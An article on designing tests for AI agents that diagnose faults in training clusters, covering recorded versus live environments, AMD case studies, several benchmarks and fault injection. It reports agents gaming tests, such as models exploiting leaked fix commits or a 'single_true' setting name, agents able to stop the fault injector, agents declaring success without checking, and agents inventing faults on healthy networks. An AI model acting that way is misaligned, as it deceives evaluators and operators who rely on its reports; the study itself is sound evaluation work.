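A recorded incident contains only the data someone saved at the time, so an agent studying it can't start a profiler, rerun the job, or remove a machine to see whether the job speeds up. Testers can accept this limit, reduce it by saving more data, or avoid it by giving the agent a running system.

### Three designs

The simplest test gives the agent a fixed set of files, such as a log, the job's settings and a copy of the code. The tester chooses the files, and may do part of the diagnosis for the agent by leaving out irrelevant ones.

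A frozen system replaces the bundle with query tools. For example, the tester might save a cluster's whole metrics database and let the agent decide which machine, metric and period to look at. The agent can combine the data in ways the original engineers never tried, but every answer comes from the saved data.

A live system keeps running while the agent works, and the agent's commands change its state. It can be a real cluster, a small job or an emulated network.

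| What the agent tries | Fixed bundle | Frozen system | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a metric that nobody recorded | Impossible | The query finds nothing | It can start collecting the metric, but only from now on |
| Rerun the job | Impossible, though it may be able to run small pieces of the code | Impossible, unless the tester saved a rerun | The job runs again, and the fault may or may not recur |
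| Remove a machine | It can only recommend this | It can only recommend this, unless the tester saved the outcome | The job runs without the machine, and the agent sees the effect |

Gaps in a fixed record can mislead an agent. If it queries Prometheus, a widely used metrics database, for a metric that nobody collected, it gets an empty result instead of an error. An agent that took the empty result to mean zero network errors would rule out the network without evidence. A tester can prevent this mistake by making the query tool report that the metric doesn't exist.

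Like a fixed record, a live system can't supply past measurements that nobody took. If a job crashed an hour ago and nobody recorded GPU temperatures, the agent has to reproduce the crash while logging them.

### AMD's slow job

Five case studies that AMD published in March 2026 show what an agent can do with stored metrics. AMD's launch software puts GPU, server, network and training metrics into one Prometheus database on disk, so the data survives a crash. The agent, either Cursor or Claude Code, runs in a container on the cluster's login node and needs no GPU. It can read logs, query the database and search the source code of the training program. AMD doesn't let it submit, cancel or change jobs, so that an agent's mistake won't affect running work.

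One case is a routine performance profile of a 64-GPU run. The other four are diagnoses of jobs on 24 servers with 192 GPUs. In the clearest of them, a job ran without errors but too slowly. Its speed, in tokens per GPU per second, changed in steps, and the agent matched each change to servers that had to resend data over the network:

| Training steps | Speed | Servers resending data |
|---|---|---|
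| 0–96 | 3,293 | None named |
| 97–216 | 2,620 | chi2822 |
| 217–250 | 3,288 | None named |
| From 252 | 2,520 | chi2834 and chi2882 |

The agent blamed these three servers and a fourth, chi2835. The other 20 had never retransmitted anything. The job seems to have still been running at the time, so the database was still growing, but the agent only read from it. A copy of the database saved at that moment would have supported the same diagnosis.

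To confirm this, the user had to run a new job on a cluster, leaving out the four servers. The job ran at 3,287, which was 30% faster than the degraded speed and almost equal to the healthy one.

The rerun is good evidence that the fault lay among the four servers, but it doesn't show that all four were faulty. The original job had also recovered by itself for 34 steps, so a rerun on the same 24 servers might have started well too. AMD doesn't report trying that, or excluding only some of the four. An operator may not care which of the four were faulty, but a tester who wants to mark an agent wrong for omitting chi2835 needs better evidence.

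A tester could turn this case into a frozen system with one recorded intervention. If the agent asked to remove the same four servers, the tester would show it the metrics of the second job. But an agent might reasonably ask to remove only the two servers that were resending data at the end, and nobody has recorded that run. There are 10,626 ways to choose four servers out of 24, so a tester can record runs for only the most likely requests. The tester would also have to hide the second job until the agent asked for it, because AMD's agent can open the folder that holds the output of all jobs.

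### AMD's other diagnoses

In the second diagnosis, the agent could settle the main question without a rerun. A job died at step 71, and its coordinator reported that tasks 8 and 10 had stopped sending heartbeats, the regular signals that show a process is alive, and had therefore crashed. But task 8's own log contained this report, which a crashed process could not have written. The time limit for heartbeats was 900 seconds, so the agent checked the metrics for the 15 minutes before the job died. Throughout that period, the servers running tasks 8 and 10 had healthy networks and their GPUs drew about 900 watts, as on the server running task 9. All three servers stopped at the same moment.

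These records show that the processes were alive, but not what blocked the heartbeats. AMD traced that to the source code of JAX, the library underneath the training program. AMD had seen the same failure repeatedly before it had the database, and its engineers could not tell then whether the processes had crashed. A test built from those earlier incidents would have been much harder, and perhaps impossible, because even a capable agent would have lacked these records.

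In the third diagnosis, a job restored from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than an identical job started from scratch (3,261 versus 3,295). GPU use, power, network errors and disk activity were about the same in both databases, but the number of threads ready to run averaged about 18 per server in the fresh job and 35 in the restored one. The agent then found that the restored job had set up two extra rounds of GPU communication while loading the checkpoint, and traced them to code that never shut down the associated threads.

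AMD says most monitoring systems don't collect this thread count. An agent given fixed records without it would have seen two apparently identical jobs and had no lead, but on a live cluster it could have counted the threads itself.

To confirm this diagnosis, AMD did another run with two patches. One removed the leftover threads, and the other prevented the extra compilation during loading that AMD says also slowed the job. The restored job reached 3,290, which supports the two explanations together but doesn't separate them.

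The last diagnosis rests on timing alone. A mixture-of-experts job began to slow down around step 450, and the agent found nothing wrong with temperatures, power, networks, processors or storage. It then noticed that the load-balancing loss had jumped at the same step. This term penalizes the model for sending too much text to some experts and too little to others. The agent concluded that the penalty had pushed the model into a new routing pattern that needed more communication. That is plausible, but something else could have caused both the slowdown and the jump in the loss. A tester could check this by resuming the job from a checkpoint before step 450 with a different penalty, but AMD doesn't report doing so.

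AMD, the vendor, chose to publish these successes and doesn't report how many other investigations failed. It says that several of the cases were hard to attribute at first and took repeated analysis and correction. Its engineers also added or revised instructions in the agent's runbooks after the slow network, the false crash and the leftover threads. An agent that uses the current runbooks would have an unfair advantage if tested on these incidents again.

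### Benchmarks built from records

An early benchmark for AI clusters, described in *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), gave the model even less to search than a bundle of files. Shi and colleagues wrote 150 questions by hand and collected over 200 problem reports from GitHub, taking the cause of each problem from the developers' replies. In a written question, the author has already picked out the relevant facts. They also tested their agent on a single fault for which it had to gather its own evidence, a GPU they had throttled to a much lower frequency. The agent found and resolved the problem within minutes, and they estimate that a senior engineer with conventional detection software would have needed almost an hour.

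*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding benchmark of 120 real bugs from 11 large distributed systems, including the coordination service ZooKeeper, though it does not cover training jobs. The agent receives an incident report, any logs or stack traces that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people labelled each bug independently and then agreed on the answer.

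GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did best, covering 72.6% of the faulty blocks to Claude Opus 5.5's 71.8%. Astra's coverage of faulty files was higher, at 86.1%, but only 46% of the blocks it named were correct. On 14 of the 120 bugs, its coverage differed by more than 20 percentage points between attempts.

Scores depended heavily on what the bug report contained. Among bugs without a usable stack trace, Astra covered 94.8% of the faulty blocks when the report named the faulty function, and 65.6% when it named none of the relevant code. The same agent could get very different scores on the same bug if two testers described it differently.

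An agent can have the right evidence and still miss it by searching badly, as happened with one ZooKeeper bug. Every attempt had the same server log, which contained the decisive exception. Successful attempts searched the log for the word "Exception", while failed ones looked at particular lines or searched for messages about leader elections, and found unrelated errors.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to agents having no easy way to check a diagnosis. In the 124 runs they examined, the agent finally blamed a file outside the first two it had opened only 21% of the time. Most of these runs used older models, so newer ones may revise their diagnoses more readily. But any fixed record has this problem, because the agent cannot run an experiment that would disprove a wrong hypothesis.

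OpenRCA, another benchmark in this group, only requires the agent to identify the faulty service, machine or resource from telemetry, not the responsible code.

### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI turned some of its own engineering delays, an unusually relevant source of incidents, into a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It still listed the test among its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, but had dropped it by July 2026. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 system card that a review found some problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret.

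The card doesn't explain why the problems were unsolvable. They may have lacked necessary evidence, since the engineers who solved the original problems could run new experiments. Whatever the reason, a low score on the old test could reflect flaws in the test as much as the model's limitations. The episode also shows that an organization can build unanswerable questions from its own incidents even with the original engineers, code and data at hand. Outsiders who work from published traces are more likely to make this mistake and less likely to discover it.

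The replacement test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which experienced researchers took hours to days to solve. In six tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but solved only some of the difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the new test and repeats the reason for retiring the old one.

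Before scoring any agent, a tester can look for unsolvable incidents by having an engineer who doesn't know the answers try each one with exactly the files and tools the agent will get. If a competent engineer can't solve an incident, the tester should add evidence or treat it like the failed Acme job, whose cause nobody can determine from the record.

### Benchmarks with a system to repair

Live benchmarks for agents mostly use web services, because these are cheap to run and break. *SREGym*, by Clark, Su and colleagues, runs applications such as a hotel booking site on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. It injects faults into the application, its settings, the operating system or the simulated hardware. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and run commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the fault. The benchmark has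 90 problems.

SREGym can also create harmless disturbances. In one problem, a web shop's front end lacks the address of the shopping-cart service, while an unrelated service is short of memory. The agent Stratus raised the memory limit but never discovered that the address was missing. OpenAI's Codex looked at the failed cart requests, saw that the address was missing and restored it.

The table gives success rates without and with such disturbances:

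| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 65.2% → 64.0% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 65.5% | 54.8% → 40.2% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% → 38.9% | 60.6% → 57.3% | 32.9% → 30.4% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between diagnosis and repair matters more here than the ranking. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 35 to 59% of runs. Some applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and others saw that the problem persisted and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

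A test on a fixed record doesn't reward this kind of persistence. Persistence deserves some credit on a web service, where an attempt takes seconds or minutes and affects few machines. On a training cluster, each attempt may restart the whole job. Four ten-minute attempts on 192 GPUs would use 128 GPU-hours. Tests that apply this design to training jobs should therefore count the attempts as well as the final repairs.

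Access to a live system also doesn't ensure that an agent asks for the right evidence. In one SREGym problem, reads from a disk fail intermittently. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the kernel log or the disk's health report. A fixed record might well have included both, which would have hinted at a disk problem. The live version tests whether the agent thinks to check the disk without that hint. But the test is fair only if the injected fault leaves the traces a real one would. If the injector only makes read commands fail, the disk's health report will show no problem.

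ITBench has a similar purpose, and Clark and colleagues also classify it as a live benchmark. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 310 ITBench runs with one agent and three models. Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the correct causes on average, Kimi K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%. These figures measure recall, and the models could name up to three to five causes, so they are a poor measure of how often the first answer was right.

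According to Sebin and colleagues, the strongest predictor of failure was poor checking, where an agent declared success without verifying it. They recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. Their article is inconsistent about how serious the problem is, because it later lists poor checking among the errors agents can recover from. The recommendation makes sense either way, but only in a live system, because an alert in a recording stays on whatever the agent does.

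### Healthy networks

In most of these benchmarks, the agent is told, at least implicitly, that something is broken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a user's complaint about a computer network, but in 72 of its 200 scenarios the complaint is mistaken and the network is healthy. The agent can run tests and commands through 22 tools. The benchmark emulates eight networks of 4 to 32 devices, with real routing software in containers on one workstation.

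The three agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 when there was a fault to find. Complaints that blamed the wrong device hardly affected them, because their own tests led them to the real fault. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82. An agent called SADE reported a nonexistent fault in 24% of the runs it completed, a simple agent based on GPT-5 in 16%, and Claude Code in 11%. They usually disproved the user's complaint correctly, but then kept testing until they found a harmless oddity to blame.

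Claude Code did much worse when complaints were vague. When Tseng and colleagues removed addresses and device names from an already uncertain complaint, it blamed a healthy network in 74% of completed runs and failed to answer in almost half of all runs. It went from the best of the three agents to the worst, although the networks were the same.

Users of training clusters sometimes make vague complaints, such as that a job "seems slower this week". There may be no fault behind such a complaint, so a tester should include healthy jobs. Recordings of these jobs can work, but a live job is fairer when the complaint is about an occasional problem, because the agent can watch for it or repeat a measurement.

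Live testing is affordable at this scale. A run takes about six minutes, and a full pass takes about 59 hours and costs around US$165 in model fees. These figures suggest that a full pass is 600 runs, with all three agents tested on all 200 scenarios, at roughly 28 cents per run. The low cost depends on networks small enough to run on one workstation, and nothing in them resembles a collective operation across thousands of GPUs.

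### Clues the tester left behind

An agent that can explore more is more likely to find something that gives the answer away. In an early version of DistDebug-Bench, the copies of the code still contained later changes, including the fixes. A filter flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4 for mentioning the original bug's identifier. After Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed the later changes, the filter flagged four.

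Small clues in a test environment can give away the answer. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred that only one would, because the name of a setting in the environment included "single_true". A planted fault in a training job could leave similar clues, such as a script called "slow_rank_17" or a recently modified file.

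In a live system, an agent may also be able to find and stop the tool that injects the fault. Clark and colleagues criticize benchmarks that create symptoms with such tools, because stopping the tool is the only way to end the symptoms. An agent that does this has not diagnosed anything that could happen on a real cluster. Clark and colleagues prefer to plant a fault that the agent can fix, such as a wrong port number. For recordings, the equivalent precaution is to delete everything written after the investigation is supposed to begin.

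### Giving the same incident in both forms

Comparing scores from different benchmarks can't show how much an agent gains from being able to act. DistDebug-Bench and SREGym differ in their faults, required answers and scoring, so 72.6% on one can't be meaningfully compared with 72.6% on the other. A direct comparison would test agents on the same incidents both as fixed records and as live environments, much as self-driving car researchers compare recorded with interactive tests.

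SREGym could supply material for comparing fixed records with live environments, since Clark and colleagues say that it can also generate fixed datasets. For training jobs, a tester could plant a fault in a small job and save its logs, metrics and code. Agents would be tested with only the logs, with the logs and metrics they could query, and with the running job. In each condition, they would have to name the same cause within the same limits on time and model use. If agents ranked the same in all three conditions, the tester could use the recordings for routine comparisons and keep live jobs for occasional checks. If the live job changed the ranking, the recordings would be failing to test a skill that matters.

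Such a study would need many incidents, because chance can easily hide a real effect or produce a false one. Claude Code solved 28.2% of SREGym's newest kinds of failure in a quiet system and 48.7% in a noisy one, although noise should make the task harder. Each figure comes from 13 problems with three runs each. A difference of 20 percentage points between recorded and live versions of so few incidents could also be due to chance.

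## Injecting crashes, hangs and slow machines into real jobs

Developers of fault-tolerant training systems and conventional diagnostic programs already test their work by breaking small real jobs on purpose. The method comes from web services, where engineers call it chaos engineering.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix routinely caused failures in its own service. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down virtual machines at random. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers can respond if a service fails.

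Engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix is the number of videos that users start each second. They predict that this number will stay steady, cause a realistic failure for a small group of users, and compare that group with a control group. In one example, they would disable the service that remembers where each user stopped watching. Videos can still start from the beginning, so the number of starts should hardly change. Some failures are too big to cause, such as switching off a whole Amazon region, so once a month Netflix redirects traffic as if a region had failed.

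For a training job, the measure could be tokens per second and the loss, and the control could be the same job without the fault. Netflix can limit the damage to a few users, but one stopped rank halts a whole synchronous job, which is a good reason to plant faults in small separate jobs instead of the main run.

### How to cause each fault

Killing a process is the simplest way to imitate a crash. On Linux, the SIGKILL signal ends a process at once, before it can write a last message. The operating system sends the same signal when memory runs out, so the exit code is the same in both cases. But a real memory shortage also leaves a record in the kernel log. If a tester kills a rank and labels the incident "out of memory", an agent that checks the kernel log will find no such record, rule out a memory shortage and lose points.

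Sending the SIGSTOP signal to a rank causes a hang by freezing its process without ending it. The process's network connections stay open, and the other ranks wait for it until they time out. The signal also freezes the rank's watchdog thread, so the rank can't write out its Flight Recorder log, whereas a rank stuck loading data normally could. An agent can also see in the process list that someone has stopped the process.

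A system that handles crashes well may still miss a hang. *Oobleck* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a fault-tolerant training system, runs a monitoring process on every machine, connected to a central process. When a machine dies, the connection breaks and the system reacts immediately. If a tester froze only the training process, the monitoring process would stay connected, and Oobleck would probably not detect the hang until NCCL timed out.

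Cloud companies also rent out spare machines cheaply and take them back when needed. *Bamboo* (2022), which describes a system for training on such machines, reports that Amazon gives two minutes' warning and that Google and Microsoft give 30 seconds, though Google doesn't guarantee it. A realistic test should therefore include the warning when it simulates a withdrawal but not when it simulates a sudden machine failure.

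Slow faults are harder to imitate because a planted one usually lacks some of the evidence that a natural one would leave:

| Natural fault | Planted version | What an agent would see instead |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated GPU | Lower the GPU's clock or power limit | A normal temperature and a limit that someone has set |
| Damaged cable | Cap the network adapter's bandwidth | A slow link whose error counters don't rise |
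| Congested network | Send extra traffic over the same links | Real congestion, but from a test program |
| Overloaded GPU | Run extra calculations on it | An unfamiliar process on the machine |
| Rank that arrives late | Add a sleep to its code | The sleep command in the call stack |

These differences matter a great deal to an agent that can read temperatures, process lists and source code, but hardly at all to a program that looks only at timing. Injecting corrupted numbers requires other methods, such as flipping bits during a calculation.

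### Two thousand cancelled jobs

PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a test of torchft, a library that keeps a job running when some of its machines fail. The cluster had 300 L40S GPUs in 30 hosts, and the model had one billion parameters. Each host formed a replica group with its own copy of the model. When a group fails during a step, the others discard that step's gradients and continue without it. The failed group restarts and copies the current parameters from a healthy group, so the job doesn't need checkpoints.

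Each group ran as a separate job in the Slurm scheduler. One script caused failures by cancelling one of these jobs, and another checked every five seconds for missing groups and restarted them.

| | Fixed interval | Random interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 60 seconds | 0 to 30 seconds, 15 on average |
| Planted failures | 1,100 | 1,015 |
| Average groups taking part | 29.6 of 30 | 18.9 of 30 |
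| Successful steps | 5,145 of 6,249 (82.3%) | 268 of the first 888 (30.2%) |
| Average step time | 10.9 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Reported training efficiency | 81.2% | 13.4% |

For the first result, steps took about 11 seconds and there was one failure a minute, so failures should spoil about one step in six, leaving 83.3% of steps intact. The random schedule was a harder test because some failures hit groups that were still starting up. PyTorch reports no unrecoverable errors in that run.

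The two efficiency figures are not directly comparable. The first is the share of successful steps multiplied by the share of groups taking part. The same calculation gives 19% for the second run, and it matches the reported 13.4% only if it also accounts for the longer steps.

The test also made the most dangerous case, in which no group is healthy, much less likely. PyTorch exempted one of the 30 groups from cancellation so that this group could keep a continuous record of the run. Recovery without checkpoints works only if at least one group is healthy. In the random run, the number of groups taking part sometimes fell to one, and without the exempt group the job might have lost the model.

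An agent would learn little from these failures, because Slurm records that someone cancelled the job. Early in the first run, a real fault in one machine forced the job to shrink to 25 hosts for a while. That would have been a better case for an agent, but PyTorch doesn't explain what was wrong with the machine.

### Fixed schedules and recorded withdrawals

Oobleck prepares several pipeline layouts in advance and switches to a smaller one after a failure. Jang and colleagues tested it on 30 A40 GPUs, treating each GPU as a separate machine. In the first experiment, they removed a machine every six hours, every hour or every ten minutes until fewer than half remained. They compared Oobleck with Varuna, which goes back to its last checkpoint after a failure. On a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Varuna's speed fell from 4.02 samples per second at the lowest failure rate to 0.12 at the highest,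 while Oobleck's fell from 4.33 to 3.55.

Each run covered the same range of machine counts, so Oobleck's 18% drop should mostly reflect the time it lost reorganizing and repeating work. This fits with *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which points out that Oobleck's reorganization can add a lot of overhead when failures are frequent. ReCycle instead uses idle gaps in the pipeline to absorb the lost work, without spare servers.

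For the second experiment, Jang and colleagues replayed 12 hours of real withdrawals from Bamboo's public records of rented machines at Amazon and Google. The records also include machines that return. On average, a withdrawal happened every 7.7 minutes at Amazon and every 10.3 minutes at Google. The researchers simulated these events on their own cluster without actually removing any GPUs. Varuna made no progress on the largest model.

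A tester who borrows a failure schedule from another cluster should not expect the same ranking of systems, because the results can also depend on the hardware. Jang and colleagues were surprised by how far Bamboo fell behind Varuna in their tests. On one small model with a failure every six hours, Bamboo processed 77 samples per second and Varuna 260. They think their fast storage and 200 Gb/s network helped Varuna save and load checkpoints, whereas the machines in Bamboo's original tests had at most 10 Gb/s. They had also given each system its own best batch size.

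An agent could also learn to expect failures that are injected exactly every ten minutes. Random timing prevents this, but usually spreads failures more evenly than they occur in practice. Replaying recorded failure times, such as Bamboo's or StepFun's, avoids both problems.

### Planted faults in tests of diagnostic tools

Unlike the systems above, which only need to keep training running, a diagnostic tool has to find the faulty part. ByteDance's *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how developers test this. The tool records how far each transfer inside a collective has progressed by counting the pieces of data that the GPU has prepared, the pieces that the network adapter has sent, and the pieces whose delivery has been confirmed.

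Suppose a GPU should send 100 pieces and the transfer is running late:

- If the counts are 40, 25 and 25, data is piling up in front of the network adapter.
- If they are 40, 40 and 25, the adapter has sent the data but the network or the receiver is slow.
- If they are 25, 25 and 25, the GPU is not preparing data fast enough.

To test Mycroft, Deng and colleagues injected seven faults into a job running on 32 A100 GPUs across four machines. They shut down a network adapter, limited an adapter's bandwidth, slowed the PCIe connection inside a machine, lowered a GPU power limit, added extra computation, added extra network traffic, and delayed NCCL. To delay NCCL, they gave one of its threads a one-in-a-million chance of sleeping for one second each time it ran a certain function. Mycroft found the source of the fault within 13 seconds in every experiment.

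Mycroft did not always find the cause of a fault when it found the affected machine. It identified the machine by seeing that it finished last, and the PCIe, power and extra-computation faults all had that effect. This is enough for an operator who only wants to replace the machine, but an agent that has to name the cause would also need readings for the clock, the power limit and the PCIe connection.

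The planted faults also had to be severe enough to notice. Mycroft analyzes a slow job only if the job's communication speed halves or the interval between its collectives doubles. Deng and colleagues chose this threshold because smaller slowdowns are often harmless. The overheated GPU that PrismLLM's developers found had slowed its job by 13%, which probably would not have triggered Mycroft. Testers should plant each slow fault at several strengths and report the weakest one the agent can find.

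When a ring all-reduce hangs, Flare, a tool used at Ant Group, attaches a debugger to the stuck processes and reads which round each connection has reached. If most connections are at round 16 and one is at round 14, the fault is probably at that connection. In *Flare*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspended one of 16 A100 GPUs in a program that only communicated. Flare found the GPU in 29 to 309 seconds, depending on the communication protocol and whether the ring crossed servers. Cui and colleagues expect the time to stay constant on larger clusters because Flare inspects all GPUs at once, but this experiment had only two servers.

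The Flare paper also planted two software faults in a job on 256 GPUs. One let Python clean up unused memory at bad moments, and the other made the CPU wait repeatedly for the GPU. Normally the CPU requests work well ahead, so each request waits in a queue before the GPU starts it. When something holds up the CPU, the queue empties and the waiting times become very short. Flare compares the distribution of waiting times with that of earlier healthy jobs, and both faults produced a clear difference.

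### The same tools in production

Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Holmes, Tencent's tool for finding the cause of unusually slow steps, on production logs in which engineers had identified the faulty devices by hand. They used simulated logs only to measure speed, running programs on eight machines that wrote logs as if they were thousands of GPUs.

| Tool | Planted faults | Production |
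|---|---|---|
| Mycroft | Seven faults on 32 GPUs, all located | 1,253 analyses in two months, accuracy unknown |
| Flare | One kind of hang on 16 GPUs and two software faults on 256, all detected | 9 correct and 2 false alarms about software slowdowns in 113 jobs |
| Holmes | None | 97.2% accuracy with 2,048 GPUs and 88.2% with 8,192 |

Mycroft had been running at ByteDance for more than six months when Deng and colleagues wrote their paper. In November and December 2024 it detected 13,221 interruptions, and in 705 of its 1,253 analyses it narrowed the problem to a single network flow. ByteDance could not establish the true cause of every incident, so it is not known how many of those answers were right. The 60% in the paper's abstract is the share of analyses that finished within 20 seconds, according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives the impression that Mycroft found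 the root cause in 60% of cases.

Flare's production test is more informative because people checked all 113 jobs. The published false-positive rate of 1.9% fits two false alarms among 104 healthy jobs, which suggests that Flare missed at most one real slowdown. Both false alarms came from unusual jobs. One used images of very different sizes, so some ranks had more work than others, and the other kept part of its model on the CPU. A test with planted faults and one standard model as its healthy control would not have produced these false alarms.

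Flare also provides the closest match between a planted fault and a real one. A developer at Ant Group had left a timer switched on, which made the CPU wait for the GPU, much as the planted fault did. Flare detected the change in waiting times even though the job's speed looked normal. Switching off the timer improved GPU efficiency from 41.4% to 42.5%. The resemblance between the planted and real faults is encouraging, but this is only one case.

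Holmes names two suspect devices by default, so its reported accuracy may count an answer as correct if either one is faulty. The labels also depend on engineers having identified the faulty device correctly. But the engineers confirmed their suspicions by isolating devices and running stress tests, which is better evidence than a judgement from the logs alone.

None of these papers measures a tool's accuracy on the same faults both planted and in production, and neither does Meta's test with planted hangs. The results show that such tools work on the faults their developers chose, but not how much the tools' scores will drop on a real cluster.

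### Faults that testers rarely plant

The choice of faults to inject can mislead an agent. Over three months, Cui, Zhang and colleagues counted 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs at Ant Group. Of these, 57 were sudden, the kind a failing GPU or network causes, and 78 were lasting slowdowns from changes in code or settings. Most of Mycroft's seven faults imitate the sudden kind. An agent trained on a similar list might blame hardware too often.

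Machines also tend to fail together. In *Bamboo*, each machine keeps a copy of the layers on the next machine in its pipeline, so the job can continue after losing one machine but not two neighbours at once. Rented machines that disappear at the same moment are usually in the same data-centre zone, so Bamboo puts neighbours in different zones. A test that removes one machine at a time would not show whether this precaution works. Similarly, an agent may have to recognize that eight dead machines share a power supply or a switch, since replacing each machine would not help.

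Software can also cause this kind of shared fault. At Tencent, a new version of a network monitoring program scanned ports too often and took CPU time from training on many machines. The job slowed by about 17%, and engineers needed several hours to find the cause. To reproduce this, a tester would have to load several machines in the same way and leave a believable record of a recent update.

Intermittent faults are easy to inject but slow to investigate. Mycroft's random NCCL delay was intermittent, but it recurred often enough to analyse within seconds. Deng and colleagues describe a defective GPU that froze a job on all ranks at once without leaving an error, which ByteDance reproduced only after training on several machines for more than six hours. Waiting six hours for one occurrence on a 32-GPU test cluster would use 192 GPU-hours. A tester could save time by making the fault more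 frequent, but the agent would then not have to decide how long to keep looking.

Some problems are much less common in small jobs. Yao and colleagues found that about 17% of steps with 8,192 GPUs took at least 10% longer than average, nearly three times the share with 352 GPUs. The largest job lost more than 32 hours to these slow steps in one month. Some were caused by unrelated jobs using the same network switches, and a four-machine test cluster with no other users can't reproduce that interference. With only four machines, an agent guessing at random would also identify the faulty one a quarter of the time.

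Long runs probably often have several faults at once. Yao and colleagues found that 86% of the causes of slow steps each took engineers more than four hours to locate. Meta's Llama 3 run had an interruption about every three hours, so on a cluster of that size a slow machine could easily still be in the job when something else failed.

One fault can also hide another. Suppose a healthy step takes 10 seconds, but one slow GPU needs 12 and another needs 11. The job takes 12 seconds per step. After an agent correctly removes the slowest GPU, the step still takes 11 seconds, so the agent should notice that the job is 10% too slow and keep looking. A test with only one planted fault doesn't check whether it does.

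### Surviving a fault and explaining it

Most of the fault-tolerance experiments measure whether training continues. Chaos engineering has the same aim, which the online statement *Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes as verifying that a system works rather than how it works. In the torchft test, for example, the monitoring script restarts a missing group the same way whether a cancelled job, a faulty GPU or a programming error caused the loss.

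A system can therefore pass a survival test without diagnosing the fault. If the fault is temporary, an automatic restart is often the best response. If the cause is a broken GPU, the group may fail again each time it restarts on the same machine, and the job will keep running with less computing power while the fault remains.

Conversely, an agent could correctly explain that one rank skipped an all-reduce while the whole job sits idle for an hour. An operator would want the agent to both diagnose the failure and get the job running again, but a single score for "handling" the failure would not show which ability was missing.

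The same injected fault can test both survival and explanation if the tester measures them separately. For survival, the tester records how much training time the job loses. For explanation, the agent must identify the faulty component and the cause and give evidence, even if the job has already recovered. Automatic recovery makes explanation harder because restarting a process destroys its memory and call stack. The tester should save both before the restart, or at least record that the agent could not see them.

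## Scoring a diagnosis when the fault was planted

NVIDIA has published *fault-injection-loop*, a set of instructions and scripts for a coding agent. The agent breaks small training jobs with planted faults, has two programs diagnose each failure, and has a language model grade the diagnoses. It then repairs the diagnostic code and runs the test again. *nvrx-attr* places the loop in the nvidia-resiliency-ext repository, next to the programs it tests. NVIDIA has validated the loop only with the Megatron-LM training framework.

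### The 34 experiments

The tester chooses the fault type, the rank, the training step and the number of servers before each experiment. The default pool has 19 experiments on two servers, eight on four servers and seven on eight servers. Each server has four GPUs, so the largest job has 32 ranks. The jobs train a shortened version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Every fault occurs 15 seconds after step 5. Each job can run for at most 30 minutes, so the whole pool uses no more than 252 GPU-hours.

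| Group | Fault types | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hangs | GPU_SLEEP | 12 |
| GPU errors | GPU_ERROR | 6 |
| Crashes | SIGKILL, SEGFAULT, OS_ABORT | 8 |
| Python-level hangs | LOCK_GIL, WORKLOAD_EXC, ASYNC_EXC | 4 |
| Signals | SIGTERM, SIGINT, SIGSTOP, SIGNAL_EXC | 4 |

The loop submits two jobs at a time and waits for both to end. One program then analyzes each job's log. According to NVIDIA's *log-analysis*, fixed rules first collect evidence about training progress, error lines and checkpoints. A language model, by default NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, can then explain the main failure, and a policy recommends RESTART or STOP. Users can switch the model off, and a tester should run the pool with and without it, because the rules alone might account for most of the score.

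The other program reads the Flight Recorder logs and uses no language model. According to NVIDIA's *fr-analysis*, the program lines up the ranks' records, as PyTorch's fr_trace does, and then flags as suspects the ranks missing from the process group where the records diverge. If rank 2 in the early-return example stopped issuing collectives altogether, this program should flag rank 2.

### Five marks for each diagnosis

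The judge is a second language model, by default Qwen 3.5. It receives the true fault type, rank and step, the expected restart decision with a reason, the last 400 lines of the log, and the output of both programs. It gives five marks and a one-sentence comment:

| Mark | What the judge decides | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Restart decision | Whether it matches the expected decision | True, false, not applicable |
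| Primary rank | Whether the diagnosis blames the planted rank as the main cause | True, partial, false |
| Any rank | Whether the diagnosis mentions the planted rank at all | True, false |
| Description | Whether it correctly describes a hang, crash, signal or exception | True, partial, false |
| Location | How far the Flight Recorder analysis narrows the search | Rank, server, segment, false, no records |

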